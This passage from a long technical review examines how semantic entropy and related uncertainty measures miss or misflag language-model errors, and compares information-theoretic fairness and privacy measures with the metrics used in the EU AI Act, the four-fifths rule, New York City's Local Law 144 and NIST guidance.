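The grouping rule can create disagreement where there is none. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model sometimes dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year, but the year does not imply the full date, so the method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. If three of ten answers gave only the year, the entropy would be 0.88 bits, even though the answers do not conflict.

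For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, which treats two answers as equivalent if one implies the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule would put the year and the date together, but it can hide disagreement. The original algorithm compares a new answer only with the first member of each group. If that member is "1998", then "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998" can both join the group, and the entropy is 0 even though the dates are incompatible. Whether a difference matters depends on the user, since a historian may need only the year while a lawyer checking a deadline needs the day.

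### Errors that every sample repeats

Even perfect grouping cannot reveal an error that a model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from their claims. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied them separately in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy scored 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors and 0.82 to 0.92 on the others.

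The low scores follow almost entirely from the definition, because self-consistent errors have an entropy of 0 and no right answer can have less. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors, which semantic entropy cannot detect, therefore made up a growing share of the errors that remained. Some of the self-consistent errors might have varied under Farquhar and colleagues' more random sampling.

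Reasoning before answering has a similar effect. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) sampled eight answers to each problem from two sizes of Qwen3, with reasoning switched on and off, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the rate for the smaller model rose from 38% without reasoning to 51% with it. The rate rose in all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks and both sizes. It also rose in all nine comparisons limited to problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, so the increase is not explained by reasoning leaving only the harder problems unsolved.

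Reasoning still helped overall, reducing the share of problems on which most answers were wrong from 37% to 14%. The user therefore sees fewer errors, but agreement among the samples is less useful for finding those that remain.

A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples. The larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier on the internal state of a second model as it read the first model's answer, and combined it with a similar classifier for the first model. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, scores on self-consistent errors rose from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. Unlike semantic entropy, this method requires examples already marked as right or wrong.

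### Several right answers, or an unclear question

High entropy can also be a false alarm when a question has several right answers. A model asked ten times to name a desert animal might give five different correct answers, twice each. The entropy is then log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, twice as high as for the groups of 7, 2 and 1.

*Why Don't You Know?* measures this effect with 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single right answer, one has several, and one is too vague to answer without clarification. For the vague questions, any response other than a request for clarification counts as an error. The scores use the same scale as the original tests, where 0.5 corresponds to guessing.

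| Model and method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with vague questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.782 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, semantic entropy | 0.847 | 0.648 | 0.745 |
| GPT-4.1, semantic entropy | 0.731 | 0.620 | 0.715 |
| GPT-4.1, asked how confident it is | 0.921 | 0.625 | 0.662 |

The large Llama model does much worse than the small one when there are several right answers. This may be because the small model has often learned only one of them and repeats it, while the large model has learned several and alternates between them, which looks like uncertainty.

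When questions were vague, the models almost never asked for clarification. They usually settled on one interpretation and answered consistently, so entropy was lower than for ordinary errors.

Asking GPT-4.1 for its confidence worked far better than semantic entropy when a question had one right answer, but had no advantage when there were several. The same general pattern held for the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 with other methods. When several answers were right, counting the groups of answers, a crude measure related to semantic entropy, did slightly worse for GPT-5.6 than discarding answers at random. The comparison does not include the count-based version of semantic entropy for these two models, although that version needs only the text of the answers.

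### Splitting uncertainty into noise and ignorance

A user would like to know whether answers vary because the model lacks information or because the question allows different answers. Machine-learning researchers have long made a similar distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or noise in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster who may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% but have too little data to be sure of that estimate.

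The usual way to separate the two is to rearrange the definition of mutual information:

H(Y) = H(Y|Θ) + I(Y;Θ)

Y is the outcome and Θ stands for the possible predictive models. The conditional entropy, H(Y|Θ), is the average uncertainty within each model and represents noise. The mutual information, I(Y;Θ), is the disagreement between models and represents ignorance. In practice, researchers often train five to ten networks from different random starting points and compare their predictions. With two models that forecast rain, the results in bits are:

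| Forecasts | Total | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 60% and 40% | 1 | 0.971 | 0.029 |
| 100% and 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The middle row has the same figures as the lender with approval rates of 60% and 40%. Semantic entropy uses samples from a single model and measures only total uncertainty, which Farquhar and colleagues did not try to divide into parts.

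### Objections to the split

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the equation but dispute what its terms mean. Suppose a learner knows nothing about a coin and considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. One would expect its uncertainty to be entirely ignorance, but the formula attributes 0.72 bits to noise and only 0.28 to ignorance. Mutual information, the ignorance term, reaches its maximum of 1 bit for a learner who knows much more, namely that the coin has either two heads or two tails. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses, not ignorance.

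They also object that mutual information changes when the range of plausible probabilities moves without getting wider. They give 0.04 bits for a range from 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.08 bits for one from 0.45 to 0.85. Direct calculation gives 0.039 and 0.043, so the second figure appears to be a mistake. The objection still holds, because the equally wide range from 0.6 to 1 gives 0.068 bits.

Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on increasing shares of the available data, from 1% to 100%. The estimate of noise should not depend on the amount of training data, but in three of four cases it started high and fell as data was added. When they reduced the images to 3 by 3 pixels, accuracy fell sharply, but the estimate of ignorance mostly stayed very low.

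*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that both terms are only estimates of what would happen with unlimited data. After enough tosses, the remaining uncertainty about the next toss would be 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a two-headed one. The 0.72 bits is an average over all the coins the learner considers possible, and may be far from the true value for the actual coin. The paper also argues that the right measure of uncertainty depends on the decision. Variance suits someone who has to give a single number and is penalized by the squared error, while entropy suits someone who reports probabilities and is given a logarithmic penalty. According to the paper, no measure computed from the model alone can show that the model is trustworthy, so users also need tests against outside evidence.

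### What the split can still do

Defenders of mutual information can point to experiments by Bickford Smith and colleagues, in which it worked better than total entropy for choosing which examples people should label next. The researchers suggest that it works because it approximates how much the next example will change the model's parameters, even when it predicts the long-run reduction in uncertainty poorly.

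A second defence applies to questions with exactly one right answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) defines ignorance as the divergence D_KL(p*‖p) between the true distribution of answers p* and the model's distribution p. With one right answer, this is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives it. If a model's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.7, so the model's ignorance is at least 0.51 bits. In general, high entropy or high mutual information guarantees high ignorance. A model with low entropy can still be wrong on a given question, but Tomov and colleagues prove that confident errors must be rare if the model is accurate on average.

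These guarantees fail when a question has several right answers. Suppose a model divides its probability equally among three drugs for type 2 diabetes. If the true distribution is the same, the model's ignorance is zero. If only one of the drugs is right, its ignorance is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The model's predictions are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those predictions can distinguish them. Existing methods performed close to chance on two new datasets of such questions.

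Their definition of ignorance has its own difficulty, because they estimate the true distribution from how often facts occur together in text. When a model is asked to name one essential component of a fire, the counts used are 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. A model that always answered "oxygen" would always be right, but its ignorance would be infinite because it gives heat and fuel no probability.

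The two categories also fit language poorly. Ambiguity in a question counts as noise, which is supposed to be irreducible, but a user can often remove it by rephrasing the question. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the categories insufficient for language models, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) continues the argument over what "epistemic" means.

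Some researchers therefore measure ambiguity separately. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines uncertainty scores with a measure of the question's ambiguity. This improved error prediction in every setting tested, with a score of up to 0.904 on trivia questions, but the method needs training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) instead estimates ambiguity from the possible meanings of the question, before the model answers it. Given "Who won the championship in 2024?", a system could detect that the sport is missing and ask the user for it, without generating ten answers that all assume the same sport.

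## What laws and assessors ask for, and what a number of bits can tell them

A company that sells CV-sorting software in Europe will have to document how well it works, and an employer that uses such software in New York City has to publish an audit of it. Neither has to report mutual information or entropy. Laws and official guidance mostly refer to rates, ratios and resistance to attacks, or let the company choose the metric.

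### Europe: appropriate levels and unfinished standards

The EU AI Act places its main requirements on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or denies people credit, so the Act would cover the lender who approves 60% of one group and 40% of another. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires such systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare the accuracy metrics and levels in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't specify which metrics to use. It directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Under cybersecurity, providers must address adversarial examples and poisoned training data "where appropriate".

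A provider could therefore declare a figure in bits, but would have to justify that choice. McCormack and Bendechache (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the Act also requires providers to document why the metrics suit the system and how accurate the system is for particular groups.

The Act sets no fairness metric either. Providers must look for biases in their data that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and most measures of bias, in bits or in percentage points, require knowing each person's group. Ethnicity, religion and health are special categories of personal data, which the European Union lets providers process to detect bias only when strictly necessary, for example because synthetic or anonymised data would not work. Providers must not give other parties access to the data, and must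 delete them once they have corrected the bias. An outside auditor may therefore have to rely on figures that the provider computed. This is a particular drawback for mutual information, which does not show which group is worse off, because the auditor could not check the data to find out.

These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable after delays in preparing technical standards. According to the European Parliament's October 2026 research briefing, *AI Act*, the rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

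A system that conforms to a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, so the standards will probably do more than the Act itself to determine which metrics companies use. The Commission requested them in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how providers manage quality.

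The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the entry for the November version from DIN, the German standards institute, says the standard covers "concepts, measures and requirements" for bias. This includes bias that providers and deployers do not want "according to their specification of the AI system", which appears to leave part of the definition to the companies being assessed.

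An older technical report, CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023*, has sections on equalized odds, equality of opportunity, demographic parity (another name for statistical parity), predictive equality and other metrics. None of the section headings mentions mutual information or entropy, although MIFair can express all four named criteria as mutual information. A committee that chose one of these criteria for the new standard would be making a decision about who gets jobs and loans. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the European standards bodies, lists legitimacy, feasibility and fundamental rights among the limits of standardisation.

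### Selection ratios in American hiring

The best-known numerical threshold for discrimination is the American four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, federal agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. For example, rates of 60% and 40% give 0.40/0.60 = 0.67, which is below the threshold of 0.8. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few people.

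The rule's standing is now uncertain. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department issued a legal opinion that the Uniform Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, then removed references to them from its regulations, but it still requires federal employers to use job-related selection methods. The law firm NT Lakis, in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, expects little practical effect on private employers.

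The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, plans to rescind the guidelines. The National Law Review notes that this is a statement of intent and does not change the law. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the agency has sent its proposal to the White House for review. Even a final rescission would not repeal the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Act's disparate-impact provisions protect workers from unfair barriers, including ones that AI creates.

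New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, uses the same ratio without the threshold. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The city's rules require these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but let the auditor leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has still met the audit requirement, although a rejected candidate might use the figure in a legal claim.

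### Privacy: the chance of extraction, and ε

The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, issued an opinion on AI models in December 2024. Developers sometimes argue that data protection law does not apply to a trained model because the model is anonymous. Under the opinion, regulators should accept this only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from the model, or of obtaining them through queries, is "insignificant" given the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. The evidence can include tests of the model's resistance to membership inference, reconstruction and the reproduction of training text. The opinion gives no numerical threshold for "insignificant".

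*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2025, explains how to judge a guarantee by its ε and δ and by the unit it protects, such as a person or a single record. The unit matters because some guarantees, such as VaultGemma's, protect sequences of text rather than people. The guidelines do not set one value of ε as safe for every use. Of the quantities in these documents, ε is the closest to information theory because it limits the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, though in the worst case rather than on average.

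| Document | What it measures | Threshold | Mutual information or entropy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Accuracy, with metrics that the provider chooses | "Appropriate" | Not required |
| CEN-CENELEC's report on bias | Four group-fairness criteria, and others | None, since it is not a set of requirements | Not in the headings on metrics |
| Uniform Guidelines | Ratio of selection rates | Four fifths, as a rule of thumb | No |
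| Local Law 144 | Ratio of selection or scoring rates | None | No |
| Data Protection Board's opinion | Likelihood of obtaining personal data | "Insignificant" | No |
| NIST's guidelines | ε, δ and the unit of privacy | None for all uses | ε, a related quantity |

### How assessors work today

Most providers of hiring and credit systems will assess their own conformity with the AI Act, without an outside body. Papademas and colleagues say self-assessment is common in the field and consider its subjectivity a weakness. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a checklist from a German research institute, includes simple checks, such as whether an alert system warns people when performance drops. It lists other checks as needing judgement, such as whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use.

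McCormack and Bendechache reviewed 63 publications for criteria covering each of the seven European requirements. Fairness had by far the most developed metrics. For the other six, they could offer only starting points and metrics from the literature. On accountability, they describe work that sets out conditions for holding someone responsible but does not score them. The imbalance may exist partly because fairness between groups is easy to reduce to a few counts.

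Some researchers want to combine the requirements into one score. Papademas and colleagues propose using PageRank, the algorithm that ranks web pages by the links between them, to calculate how trust spreads among the requirements and their components. This could make an assessment more consistent, but someone still has to decide which components to link.

Ferrario describes a system's trustworthiness as a set of commitments, with a function that combines how well the system meets them into a single level over time. One of his illustrative cases suggests how such a score can mislead. A vendor offers two nearly identical face-recognition systems for border control and charges much more for one because it scores higher on the vendor's index of "system operational adequacy". It scores higher mainly because it is faster, which makes no difference to passengers who are queueing anyway. Ferrario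 recommends standardised trustworthiness reports that outsiders can audit.

### Two hiring tools that the measures rank in opposite order

Suppose one employer selects 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2, and another, hiring for a more competitive job, selects 3% and 1.5%. The groups are equal in size. The second employer's overall selection rate is 2.25%, so its mutual information is

I(A;D) = H(0.0225) − ½H(0.03) − ½H(0.015) = 0.1553 − 0.0972 − 0.0562 = 0.0019 bits

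| Selection rates | Ratio | Mutual information in bits | Shortfall per 1,000 applicants from group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% and 40% | 0.67 | 0.029 | 200 |
| 3% and 1.5% | 0.50 | 0.0019 | 15 |

The second employer is worse by the ratio, but the first is 15 times worse by mutual information. The second employer rejects almost everyone, so a typical decision carries little information about the applicant's group. Dividing the mutual information by the entropy of the decision gives 0.029 for the first employer and 0.012 for the second, so the order stays the same.

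Both rankings are defensible. A qualified applicant from group 2 has half the chance of an applicant from group 1 at the second employer and two thirds of the chance at the first. But far more people miss out at the first, which might matter more to an agency deciding where to send its inspectors.

Unlike mutual information, the ratio also has the weakness of depending on which outcome one counts. Suppose a benefits office flags 3% of one group and 1.5% of another for a fraud investigation. The favourable outcome is not being flagged, so the ratio is 97% to 98.5%, or 0.98. This is well above four fifths, although one group is investigated at twice the rate of the other. The mutual information is 0.0019 bits whichever outcome one counts.

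### Why a limit in bits has no ready meaning

No single number of bits corresponds to the four-fifths rule. The table shows pairs of selection rates that lie exactly on the threshold, again for groups of equal size:

| Selection rates | Ratio | Mutual information in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% and 80% | 0.8 | 0.108 |
| 50% and 40% | 0.8 | 0.0073 |
| 10% and 8% | 0.8 | 0.00088 |
| 1% and 0.8% | 0.8 | 0.00008 |

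The figures differ by a factor of more than 1,300. A regulator who set the limit at 0.0073 bits would approve the employer with rates of 3% and 1.5%, a ratio of 0.5. They would reject an employer with rates of 98% and 88%, where the ratio is 0.90 but the mutual information is 0.031 bits. Unequal group sizes would change the figures again.

The four-fifths threshold is also a convention, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer 0.8 to 0.75. But people can understand the selection rates it compares, and after decades of use, employers and lawyers have an idea of what follows from failing it. A rejected applicant can tell a court that people like her had half the chance of a job. If she said instead that the employer's decisions revealed 0.0019 bits about her group, the court would need an expert to explain the figure, probably by going back to the selection rates.

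Privacy is more promising, because theorems can convert bits into an attack's chance of success. Under Xiao and Devadas' result, an attacker who starts with a 50% chance of guessing membership can reach at most 56% if the leakage is 1/128 nat. A regulator could at least debate whether that is "insignificant", though the figure is only an average.

### Construct validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) treats fairness as a construct, something researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can. Social scientists have long had this problem with concepts such as intelligence and socioeconomic status. They test whether a measure has construct validity, meaning that it captures the concept it is named after. The paper applies several of these tests to algorithmic systems.

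The simplest is face validity, or whether the measure looks plausible. Kumar and colleagues' interpretability score probably fails, because on handwritten digits it measures how easy it is to tell which digit an image shows. Mutual information between group and decision is a plausible measure of fairness, because a decision that depends on ethnicity is at least a reason for suspicion.

Mutual information does worse on content validity, which requires a measure to cover the important parts of the concept, because it omits which group is worse off and whether the employer had a good reason for the difference. Its convergent validity, or agreement with other accepted measures of the same concept, is mixed. Mutual information and the selection ratio indicate perfect equality in the same cases but, as the two employers show, can rank two unequal systems differently.

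Another test, consequential validity, concerns the effects of using the measure. If the lender with approval rates of 60% and 40% cut them to 6% and 4%, its mutual information would fall 95%, from 0.029 to 0.0015 bits, and a regulator who rewarded low figures would reward the cut. But group 2 would still have two thirds of group 1's chance of a loan, and in both groups, nine out of ten applicants who would have been approved before would be refused.

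Jacobs and Wallach also argue that fairness is essentially contested, so people can disagree about what it means without anyone being mistaken. Conflicts among fairness criteria are partly disagreements of this kind, and a better estimator would not settle them.

### What a joint distribution leaves out

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, object to how researchers reduce a social setting to variables before measuring anything. One common error, which they call the framing trap, is to model the algorithm but not the people and institutions around it. For instance, a risk score in a criminal court affects a defendant only through what a judge does with it. Another error, the formalism trap, is to assume that a mathematical definition can capture a concept such as fairness, which also depends on procedure and context and is contested.

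For human oversight, the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. Suppose a hiring tool recommends half of the applicants and a recruiter follows every recommendation. The mutual information between recommendation and decision is 1 bit. It would also be 1 bit if the recruiter studied each application carefully and happened to agree every time, or if the recruiter always did the opposite. It would be zero if the recruiter ignored both the tool and the applications and tossed a coin. Mutual information measures how well the recommendations predict the decisions, but oversight also depends on whether the recruiter has the time, knowledge and authority to disagree.

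Contestability, the ability to challenge a decision, has a similar problem. Two lenders could have identical records of applicants and decisions, even though one corrects errors within a week of a complaint and the other ignores complaints. If nobody complained during the audit, every information quantity computed from their records would be the same. An auditor could usefully add variables for complaints and their outcomes, but these would describe only past cases, whereas an applicant with a right to challenge a decision can insist on a review even if nobody has asked for one before.

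Consent depends on how an organisation obtained its data, which a leakage figure does not measure. If two hospitals held statistically identical records and released them with the same noise, the leakage would be equal even if only one had asked its patients. Leakage and fairness figures do not settle accountability either. If a tool's supplier and the employer blame each other for a wrongful rejection, lower leakage or a fairer selection rate does not establish which of them owes the candidate an answer.

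### What bits can still do

Most of the same objections apply to other metrics. A selection ratio of 0.5 can result from hiring two people out of 100 in one group and one out of 100 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ratio also leaves out people who never applied, and ε does not show whether anyone agreed to the collection of the data. According to Burrows, the question for any screening device under the Civil Rights Act is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" That question concerns the validity of the hiring tool, which neither a ratio nor a number of bits can establish. The critique is therefore an argument against relying on any one metric, though it is stronger against a metric whose scale few people understand.

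Mutual information is easier to justify as a developer's tool for comparing models than as a regulator's limit. If two models select the same overall share of applicants from the same two equal-sized groups, the one with fewer bits also has the smaller gap and the higher ratio, unless the two are tied. The reversal between the two employers arises because their overall selection rates are so different. Developers can also use bits to find trade-offs. With Hamman and Dutta's decomposition, they can calculate how much unfairness must remain under one criterion if the system satisfies another, before debating thresholds.

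An auditor can also use mutual information to decide where to look. Multiplying a plug-in estimate by 2N ln 2, where N is the number of records, gives the statistic of a standard significance test, the G-test. For two groups and two outcomes, chance alone produces a value above 3.84 in about 5% of samples. At the second employer, 0.0019 bits gives

2 × 10,000 × 0.693 × 0.00188 = 26

for 10,000 applicants, far above the threshold. The same rates would need about 1,470 applicants to reach it, while rates of 60% and 40% would need about 95. A figure that looks negligible can thus be strong evidence that group and decision are related. Because the test works for any number of categories, with a suitable threshold for each case, an auditor could run it on dozens of attributes and combinations, correct for the number of tests, and then examine the selection rates wherever it raises a flag.

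Scores for individual records can serve the same purpose in privacy. A developer could rank training texts by how many bits of each the model has memorised, and try to extract the highest-ranked ones first. This could help testers gather the evidence from attacks that the Data Protection Board's opinion calls for, although a low score would not show that a text is safe from attack.
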